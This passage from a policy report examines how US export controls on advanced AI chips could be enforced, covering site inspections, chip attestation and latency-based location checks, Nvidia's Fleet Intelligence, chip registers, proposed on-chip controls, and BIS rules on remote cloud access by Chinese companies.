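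We assume that a pair of officers can complete 40 visits a year and that each officer costs $300,000 a year, including travel. The last column compares the number of visits with the estimated total of around 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts.

| Officers | Annual cost | Visits a year | Visits as a share of 500 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.2 million | 80 | 16% |
| 10 | $3 million | 200 | 40% |
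| 26 | $7.8 million | 520 | 104% |

On these assumptions, an annual visit to every large data centre would cost about 1.5% of the $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks. BIS could start with fewer officers, since many of the sites don't hold AI hardware and most of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States. But its existing agents have other work, and the one in the affidavit is also responsible for firearms exports.

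Inspections planned around large data centres could also miss some kinds of smuggling. In the Supermicro case, the inspections took place in rented warehouses, which wouldn't appear on any list of data centres. BIS would do better to choose servers to inspect from delivery records, which the November 2026 rule should improve for the five newly licensed countries.

BIS could also require exporters to pay for independent inspections, as it already does for laboratory tests of H200s going to China. That would save public money, but BIS should choose the inspector or at least the sample. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has created two senior compliance posts and a board committee on export controls. Nvidia's staff could visit far more sites than a small government team. However, the company's part in the Megaspeed case is a good reason to have someone else check a sample of their results.

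## Verifying a chip's identity and location remotely, and keeping a register

Remote checks can run every day without anyone travelling, whereas an inspection shows only what was in a building on one day. The checks work only on accelerators that are switched on and connected. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use remote checks. Congress is also close to passing a bill that would require these checks, or some substitute, for advanced chips sold abroad.

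### How a chip proves its identity

Because an owner can edit the serial numbers that a server's software displays, attestation has each chip sign its answers with a secret key that the owner can't read. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The maker sets a secret key in the chip during manufacture. On the H100, according to Ansari, Nvidia fuses it into the silicon.
2. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signature, but only the secret key can produce one.
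3. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, and signs the measurements together with the challenge.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurements with the values the maker expects.

Without a fresh challenge, an owner could record one good reply, sell the chip to a smuggler and send the recording every day afterwards.

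Nvidia offers this check through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. A program on each server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators, but it can only monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chips, because Intel (2026) lists the H100 and B200 as supported by its own attestation service, singly or several at a time. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that Nvidia's secure mode did not yet work across several accelerators. Intel's list suggests this is at least partly out of date, although attesting the accelerators in one server is much easier than securing a cluster of thousands.

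A pass means that a genuine chip with approved firmware responded at the time of the check. It does not show where the chip is, who owns it or what program it is running. It also gives no information about chips that nobody checked, as with Megaspeed's unopened boxes, so someone has to compare the responses with the maker's shipping list.

### How signal delay limits the distance

The verifier can also time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

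maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum and 200,000 in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away, or 1,000 if the signal went through fibre. The verifier should use the higher figure to rule a place out, because radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

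The table gives the shortest possible round trips from a server in Singapore, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Chip's location | Distance | At light speed | Through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.2 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 315 km | 2.1 ms | 3.2 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,430 km | 9.5 ms | 14.3 ms |
| Shanghai, China | 3,800 km | 25.3 ms | 38.0 ms |

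A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shanghai but not Bangkok.

Real replies are slower than this because cables follow indirect routes, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 8 milliseconds to answer Singapore, which puts it within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore. If signing took 2 of those milliseconds, the limit would be 900 kilometres, but a verifier who isn't sure of the signing time has to count all 8 as travel.

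Placing servers near the permitted data centres helps more than measuring reply times more precisely. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip within 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away and can't be in Singapore. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. That is less than the price of three eight-accelerator servers at $400,000 each.

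Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the accuracy of a delay check as about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some data centres in Johor are closer than that to Singapore, so the check might not show which of the two countries a chip is in, though it could still show that the chip wasn't in Shanghai.

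A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The verifier should repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since congestion can add delay but nothing can remove the signal's travel time. If a chip that is supposed to be in a well-connected hall gives no fast reply in a hundred attempts, an inspector should probably visit.

A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to receive the challenges. Without the chip's key, the computer couldn't sign them, and forwarding each one to Shanghai and back would take at least 25 milliseconds. This deception works only if the smuggler has extracted the key from the chip, so that the computer can sign the challenges itself. Scher and Thiergart therefore call protecting that key the main security problem for remote location checks.

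Some chips will be offline for innocent reasons. Honest owners may keep their clusters off the internet for security, and some chips are broken or still in boxes. If 3% of accelerators fail each year, a site with 10,000 will lose about six a week, but 400 going offline on the same day would be suspicious. The rules also need a deadline for the first check after delivery, or a buyer can leave servers "awaiting installation" indefinitely. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly went to China without Company-1 ever installing them, so a tool that starts working at installation would not have tracked them.

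### What Nvidia's tool does

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that is free to owners and operators of its data-centre GPUs and to cloud tenants. The service's program on the server can read data but cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

Nvidia's technical introduction explains the attestation but not the location check. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, citing Reuters, reports that the tool combines attestation data with the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers and estimates only the country a chip is in. Blackwell chips got this function first. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes combining server data with signal delay. According to Wccftech,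 Nvidia says the tool has no kill switch, so it could reveal that a chip had moved but couldn't stop it from working.

Martin (2026) reports the new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. BIS can use the results in audits, but it is unclear whether Nvidia will share them outside audits.

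Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but nobody outside the company has checked that figure. Even if all of those were Blackwells, they would be only about 3% of the three million Blackwell accelerators Nvidia had shipped outside China by late 2025.

The 20-mile figure is an estimate for delay checks in general, so it doesn't show how well Nvidia's tool works. An independent test would be fairly simple. A laboratory could place a few dozen accelerators in several countries without telling Nvidia where, then compare the locations the tool reports with the actual ones. It should also have specialists try to fool the tool, since a location check that works only for cooperative owners wouldn't stop smuggling.

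### The Chip Security Act and related bills

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect when advanced chips sent abroad are diverted. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the bill requires location checks. The bill's supporters say it does, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the commerce secretary may waive some of its rules. The committee's text supports ZDNet Korea's account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes software,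 firmware, hardware and physical security, with periodic on-site audits as one option. Location checks by signal delay are another. Commerce would choose among the options and would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a weakness in the wording, but Commerce could fix it because the same text requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification", which an audit announced weeks ahead would hardly provide.

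The bill's prospects improved on 3 December 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people, and says the bills changed little in the negotiations. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in early December it had not yet published or voted on the final text.

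Three other bills deal with related problems:

| Bill | Main provision | Status in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Tightens limits on chipmaking equipment for China | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pays people who report illegal chip exports | Passed by the Senate, sent to the House |

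Rewarding informants may do as much against smuggling as any location check. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants would receive 10–30% of the fines collected, so a warehouse worker whose evidence led to a $100 million fine could earn $10–30 million. BIS would also have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Rewards would work even for boxed and disconnected chips, as long as somebody handling them was willing to talk.

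The industry's technical case against the Chip Security Act has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. But it has since decided to require many of its customers to use a tracking tool, so it must think that at least a basic version works. It is still unclear whether that version resists tampering.

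### What a register should record

Attestation identifies a chip and measuring signal delay narrows down where it can be, but neither shows who is responsible for it. A register would fill that gap by recording each chip's history from factory to scrapyard. Ansari compares this to how inspectors account for nuclear material, and rates it as achievable soon because so few factories make advanced chips.

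| Event | Who should report it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Foundry or OSAT, with the designer | Chip's public key, model, date |
| Sale | Seller, confirmed by the buyer | Both companies, price, delivery address |
| Installation | Owner | Board, server and rack numbers, building |
| Transfer | Old and new holders | New owner, user or address |
| Repair | Repair company | Identifiers of parts removed and fitted |
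| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | Evidence of destruction |

It is best to register individual accelerators, because they do the computing and each has its own key. Registering eight-accelerator servers instead would need only an eighth as many entries, but an owner could then swap the accelerators without having to update the register. Each entry should also list the number printed on the board, so that an inspector can find the accelerator while the server is off.

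One proposal cited by Ansari would identify chips by tiny random differences between them. These would be hard to copy, but the method needs more research. Another proposal would keep the register on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can quietly alter. That would protect old entries but do nothing about false ones, which seem the more likely problem.

BIS already has the beginnings of a register in the monthly reports on licence-free sales to the five newly licensed countries. Adding serial numbers to them would probably be the cheapest first step. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would add reports of unauthorised movements and changes of end user, but a company can report only the changes it learns about.

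### One accelerator from factory to repair shop

Suppose the packaging plant finishes a B200 in January, and Nvidia registers its public key. In February, an OEM installs the chip in a server and records the baseboard and chassis numbers. The register is accurate so far because each firm needs the same information for its own quality control.

In March the OEM sells the server to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to a Malaysian neocloud. If only the OEM reports its sale, the register still lists the distributor. When the neocloud connects the server in June, attestation identifies the accelerator and reveals the mismatch. The neocloud can then show its invoice to correct the register.

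In October one of the server's eight accelerators fails, and a repair company replaces the whole baseboard. The chassis keeps its old number, so a register of servers would show no change. But seven working accelerators, worth up to $50,000 each, have left the building with the old baseboard. If someone sells them to a buyer in China who never connects them to the internet, no remote check will find them. The register can still list the repair company as the last known holder if the repair entry stays open until the old parts turn up in another server or a recycler confirms their destruction.

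Something like the March break appears to have happened in practice. Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and Gigabyte confirmed shipping the servers to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte could identify the first buyer from its records once the machines were found, but evidently nobody had learned from those records that the machines had moved.

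Malaysia is trying to close this gap from its side. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs. He has also announced disclosures of data centres' GPU imports and power use, which are much more useful together than apart. If a company imported 8,000 H200s, they would need about 11.6 megawatts at full load, or 7 to 9 megawatts at the usual 60–80% of full load. If its computing halls averaged only 4 megawatts, perhaps 3,400 to 4,600 of the GPUs would be running, and officials could ask to see the rest.

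In a colocation building, though, Malaysia would have to require power figures from the landlord and import figures from the tenants, each with the building's address, before it could compare them.

### Proposals for controls inside the chip

Researchers have proposed hardware that would also limit what an owner can do with a chip. Ansari rates how ready 20 mechanisms are on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms, such as physical inspection, have a working version. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

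| Proposal | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Near-term | Honest reports after the first sale |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Stolen keys and disconnected chips |
| Tamper-resistant location hardware | Requires R&D | New hardware |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Off-switches | Requires R&D | Years of design and replacement |
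| Limits on links between chips | Speculative | Training spread over many sites |
| Approval of each training run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype or agreed decision process |

One off-switch design, by Petrie, scatters small security blocks across the chip. Each block allows a set amount of computation, then shuts off part of the chip unless it receives a new signed licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. However, each block is physically exposed to an attacker.

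A second design, called FlexHEG, puts a separate security processor in a sealed enclosure beside the AI chip. The processor monitors the data going in and out, and can destroy its keys or disable the chip if someone opens the enclosure. One processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a single successful attack would defeat the whole system, and nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip down. A third option uses the counters already in the H100, which track operations and data traffic. Ansari considers this the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers built the counters for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

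Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that one version of FlexHEG could probably be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. For on-chip counting of operations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, followed by 4 years for the new chips to spread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would be in widespread use by some point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Retrofitting would be faster in theory, but someone would have to open each server, and smugglers would not bring theirs in.

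The near-term measures look like the better investment for export control, because a regulator can check whether 1,000 servers are still in Malaysia without counting their operations. A treaty that limited the size of training runs would need something closer to the unfinished designs.

### Objections and replies

Security researchers have repeatedly broken protected areas in ordinary processors. Ansari gives Intel's SGX as an example, and AI chips are unlikely to do much better against a government with physical access. But each chip has its own key, so if extracting one takes weeks of laboratory work, a smuggler with 10,000 accelerators would struggle to extract them all. A register could also flag any key used to answer checks from two places. The danger is a flaw that makes extraction easy for every chip of a model. It seems realistic to aim, as Ansari argues, for hardware that shows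 evidence of tampering, backed by inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break.

The privacy objection is stronger against Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, than against location checks in general. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip could reveal only its approximate location, without giving anyone access to the building. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how busy the accelerators are, how much power they use and what errors they report. A neocloud could fairly complain that its supplier has made this compulsory. Nvidia could respond by offering a version that checks only identity and location.

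The effect on sales is uncertain. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face another layer of compliance, but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Sellers may fare worse without location checks, since Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A reliable check could give Nvidia a reason to let shipments resume.

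Chips already sold are harder to cover. The House committee's text applies to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country, so it would not cover an accelerator that stays with its present owner. Brass and Aarne think the H100's existing security features could support location checks, so software updates could add these checks to many H100s and H200s. But owners would have to install the updates, and those who bought smuggled chips have a strong reason not to. A register could at least list the chips that never enrolled, and this list would shorten as older accelerators wore out.

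A register of American chips would also omit Huawei's. This matters little for US export controls, which are meant to keep American technology from certain buyers, but it would be a serious gap in an international agreement to limit AI development. Verifiers would need to track chips from Chinese factories too, and only China could give them access to those factories.

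## Checking who uses the computing power through the cloud

A register and a location check could confirm that 1,000 accelerators are in a hall in Johor and belong to a Malaysian company without revealing that every job on them comes from Shanghai. A remote customer sends its data and program over the internet, runs them on the rented accelerators and downloads the result, and no customs office records any of these steps. After a training run, the result is a model, a file the customer can keep.

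A foreign company can get this access by signing a contract with the cloud company, directly or through a subsidiary. It can also buy from a reseller, and the cloud company then bills the reseller. Or it can pay another developer to train a model for it, in which case it may never log in to the machines.

Chinese companies have rented a great deal of computing power through the cloud. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming top-ten importers of advanced AI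 chips as US controls on China tightened. Import figures alone don't show which of those chips Chinese customers rented and which were smuggled onward.

### What section 744.24 controls

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the US export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies are headquartered in Macau or a country in group D:5, or have an ultimate parent that is. The group contains 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Lebanon and Nicaragua.

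This control depends on who uses the hardware and applies in every foreign country, unlike the country licences for Malaysia and four other countries. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate. National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. The rule therefore does not stop a Shanghai company from renting accelerators in Virginia.

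The rule adds together the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The sites need only a digital link, so they can be in different countries. If a hyperscaler runs its regions as one pool, the count could cover most of its foreign network.

The control also applies after delivery. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a "transfer (in-country)", so a data centre that bought its chips lawfully may need a licence to take on a new customer, even though no chip moves. Whoever holds the hardware is responsible for getting any licence required, even if they had no part in importing it.

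Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to the restricted companies before the rule have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and warns that operators must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although WilmerHale think BIS has the 12 million threshold in mind. An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which could mean losing its supply of new accelerators.

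Recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. To qualify, a system may only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and it can't include a model that generates text, images or other content. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone using the exemption must report the restricted company's name, the total processing performance (TPP) provided and the checks performed.

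This exemption will be hard to enforce because a customer can switch the same accelerators from ranking videos to training a language model. It may also be narrower than it looks, because it covers access provided only for a recommender. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 3,000 H100s to rank products and then uses 50 more to write product descriptions. Those 50 alone are far below the limit, but on a strict reading all 3,050 would lose the exemption. The retailer would be safer renting the 50 from an unconnected cloud provider.

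"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and BIS presumes it if the data centre can't or won't explain its customer checks. Those checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. This is wider than the licence test, which is based only on headquarters. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. BIS can also notify a company in writing that certain exports need a licence.

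### How much hardware 12 million TPP is

The table gives the largest whole number of units within the limit. The figures for the GB300 rack and AMD's MI325X come from National Law Review.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Server with eight H100s or H200s | 126,656 | 94 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,880,000 | 4 |
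| GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 3 |

A GB200 rack has a TPP of 2,880,000, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals about 4.2 racks. National Law Review uses a TPP of 36,000 per accelerator instead of 40,000, which gives 4.6 racks. With either figure, the fifth rack exceeds the limit.

The law firm WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low. It takes 95 servers to exceed it, and they need only about 1.1 megawatts of IT power. By comparison, BIS's guidance of May 2025 told exporters to concentrate on data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 6,900 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

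It still leaves room for useful work. Suppose a customer runs 757 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is about 989 trillion operations a second. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it would perform:

757 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million = about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take more than a year. The customer could train a fairly capable model within the limit, but not one of the largest.

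The limit counts chips, regardless of how long the customer uses them. On a plain reading, renting 800 H100s for one day exceeds it, while renting 700 for a year does not, although the year's rental provides about 320 times as much computing.

The limit also applies to each data centre or linked group separately. A company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected clouds, 7,500 in total, while every cloud stayed within the limit. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, though newer methods make it easier. Probably no supplier would know about all ten contracts, so this looks like the rule's largest gap. BIS could narrow it by asking clouds to report restricted customers who rent well below 12 million TPP, then adding up the reports.

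### A case with two linked sites and a reseller

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has halls in Johor and Kuala Lumpur. Its software assigns jobs to whichever hall has room, so the sites are linked. It rents H200s to four customers:

| Customer on the contract | Site | H200s | Who benefits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company | Johor | 400 | The Shanghai company | 6.33 million |
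| Singapore reseller | Kuala Lumpur | 420 | The same Shanghai company | 6.65 million |
| Thai developer | Kuala Lumpur | 200 | A Beijing company, which will receive the model | 3.17 million |
| German carmaker | Johor | 500 | The carmaker | 7.92 million |

The carmaker's accelerators don't count towards the limit. How many of the others the cloud company counts depends on how far it looks:

| What the cloud company checks | TPP it counts | Over 12 million? |
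|---|---|---|
| Only the address on each contract | 0 | No |
| Ultimate parents as well | 6.33 million | No |
| The reseller's customers as well | 12.98 million | Yes |
| Whom the developer works for as well | 16.15 million | Yes |

All 12.98 million TPP goes to one company, so the cloud company should assume it needs a licence. The last row is less certain. BIS's explanation of the rule covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in the training or provides models to it. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the rule doesn't make clear whether operators must add separate restricted customers together. The text refers to access for "companies", in the plural, so a cautious operator would add them.

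The cloud company could comply in three ways. It could withdraw 263 of the 1,020 restricted H200s, leaving 757, or apply for a licence. It could also stop running the halls as one pool, which would leave 6.33 million TPP in Johor and 9.82 million in Kuala Lumpur. That might not satisfy BIS if the Shanghai company then connected the two halls itself.

The cloud company needs the reseller's customer list before it can choose. If its contract doesn't entitle it to the list, it has to renegotiate. Until it has the list, it can't safely assume that the reseller's 420 accelerators are being used harmlessly, because the reseller's silence could be evidence that harmful use is likely.

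### Checks a cloud company can make

Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises operators to ask both who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing. No single check establishes who benefits, so a cloud company has to combine several.

| Check | What the company examines | Cost in privacy | Where it fails |
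|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Company register, directors' identity documents | Personal data of directors | The company may be a real but empty front |
| Ownership | Shareholders up to the ultimate parent | Names of private investors | Nominees and secret agreements |
| Payment | Bank, account holder, source of funds | The customer's finances | A third party may pay lawfully |
| Location | Internet addresses, login times | Movements and habits of staff | Private networks and remote desktops hide the user |
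| Size | Accelerators per customer, across sites | Small, since the bill already shows it | Customers can split orders among accounts or clouds |
| Pattern of use | How steadily accelerators run and exchange data | Clues to the customer's research | It does not reveal whom the work is for |

Checking who owns the customer probably deserves the most effort, because the law depends on its ultimate parent company. A location check is much weaker, because it could flag a German carmaker's engineer in Shanghai and miss a Shanghai company's engineer in Singapore. The cloud company should treat an unexpected location as a reason to ask about ownership.

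The pattern of use helps a cloud company test a customer's explanation. A recommender system usually handles short requests, so its activity, unlike that of a large training run, rises and falls with the number of people online. If a customer claims the recommender exemption but its 900 accelerators are running at full capacity at four in the morning, the cloud company should ask why. The reason may be innocent, since a recommender also needs training.

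The cloud company can check all this without reading the customer's data or model. It would learn more by reading them, but that would expose trade secrets and personal information to its staff and give honest customers good reason to leave. Encryption on newer accelerators can also make reading them impossible.

A cloud company can spare most customers the more intrusive checks by first looking at how many chips each one rents. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, of which 150 rent more than 50 H100s each. If an ownership check wrongly flagged 2% of honest customers, checking everyone would produce about 200 false alarms, while checking only the 150 would produce about three. A restricted company could avoid the check by renting 800 H100s through 16 accounts of 50 each, so the cloud company should also search the small accounts for shared payment details, staff and software.

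Users are harder to check in colocation, because the landlord has no user accounts. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper this was understandable, because operators had never had to disclose these details and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. He wants a secure channel for operators to report to the authorities without exposing commercial secrets.

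Malaysia plans to collect customer information under its new disclosure law, but only for GPUs that US export controls cover. Less than three months before the February deadline, its ministry said it was still asking Washington to clarify the rule. An operator that waited for official guidance from Malaysia could easily miss the deadline.

In China, the January 2026 BIS rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) similarly requires the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS would find it much harder to verify those checks in China than in Malaysia.

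### Earlier American attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The main aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names.

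President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reports in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an older order from 2021, but the department appears never to have finalised the proposal. The proposal would have covered data centres in the United States, which section 744.24 does not.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS clearer powers by extending export-control law to remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. WilmerHale reports that the bill had the support of BIS and some bipartisan support, but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

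### The dispute over "for an entity"

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or send the user any commodity, software or technology.

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. That wording is now in section 744.23. The 2023 rule did not specify whether chips that a Chinese company only rented counted as "for" that company, and many companies assumed they did not.

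BIS now claims that the 2023 wording has always covered exports for a Chinese company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The older control, as BIS reads it, and the new one catch different data centres:

| Data centre | Used by a Chinese company | Older control | New control |
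|---|---|---|---|
| 300 H100s | 200 (67%, 3.2 million TPP) | Applies | Does not apply |
| 10,000 H100s | 2,000 (20%, 31.7 million TPP) | Does not apply | Applies |
| 1,000 H100s | 800 (80%, 12.7 million TPP) | Applies | Applies |

An operator that checks only the 12 million threshold could therefore break the older rule with a very small site.

BIS's reading is plausible. If an exporter ships 1,000 accelerators to a Malaysian data centre because a Chinese company has agreed to rent them all, it is reasonable to say the accelerators are for that company. The 2009 and 2014 advice concerned the cloud service, while the 2023 rule concerned the export of the chip, so both could be right.

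Companies still have a good defence based on this history. National Law Review calls the reading retroactive and notes that in 2025 BIS disavowed other restrictions that would have limited cloud services to China. WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS's case seems strongest where someone bought the chips for a known Chinese tenant, and weakest where the tenant arrived long after the chips did.

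An operator that reports itself may admit to a violation that a court would never have found, but if it stays silent, it may have trouble getting the licence it needs by February. In either case, it needs a record of who its main remote users were when each shipment arrived.

### Should Chinese companies be able to rent?

Unless renting is also limited, an export ban mostly changes where the servers are located. BIS argues that large amounts of remote computing power can train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Whether the developer owns or rents the hardware makes little difference to what such a model can do.

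One argument for renting out chips instead of selling them is that a cloud company can cut a customer off. The operator of a data centre in Johor can withdraw access to a rented chip within minutes, whereas a chip sold and shipped to Shanghai may work there for years. The operator also has records of how much the customer used and when. Lawful rental may reduce smuggling as well, since a company that can rent accelerators has less reason to pay a smuggler's prices. Nvidia also argues that customers that lose access may turn to Chinese suppliers.

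Withdrawing cloud access is much more effective at stopping a customer from running a model than from training one. If the operator discovers a forbidden 60-day training run on day 50, it can stop the run, although the customer may already have downloaded an earlier version of the model. By day 61, the customer has the finished model. But serving it to millions of users requires accelerators every day, so withdrawing access later would still disrupt the service.

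Section 744.24 treats training and running AI models alike, but BIS reviews licence applications case by case and could set different conditions for each. It could let a Chinese company use a fixed number of accelerators to run a model it has already trained, if the operator keeps usage records and agrees to stop the service when asked. For large training runs, BIS would have to be confident about the customer before the work began.
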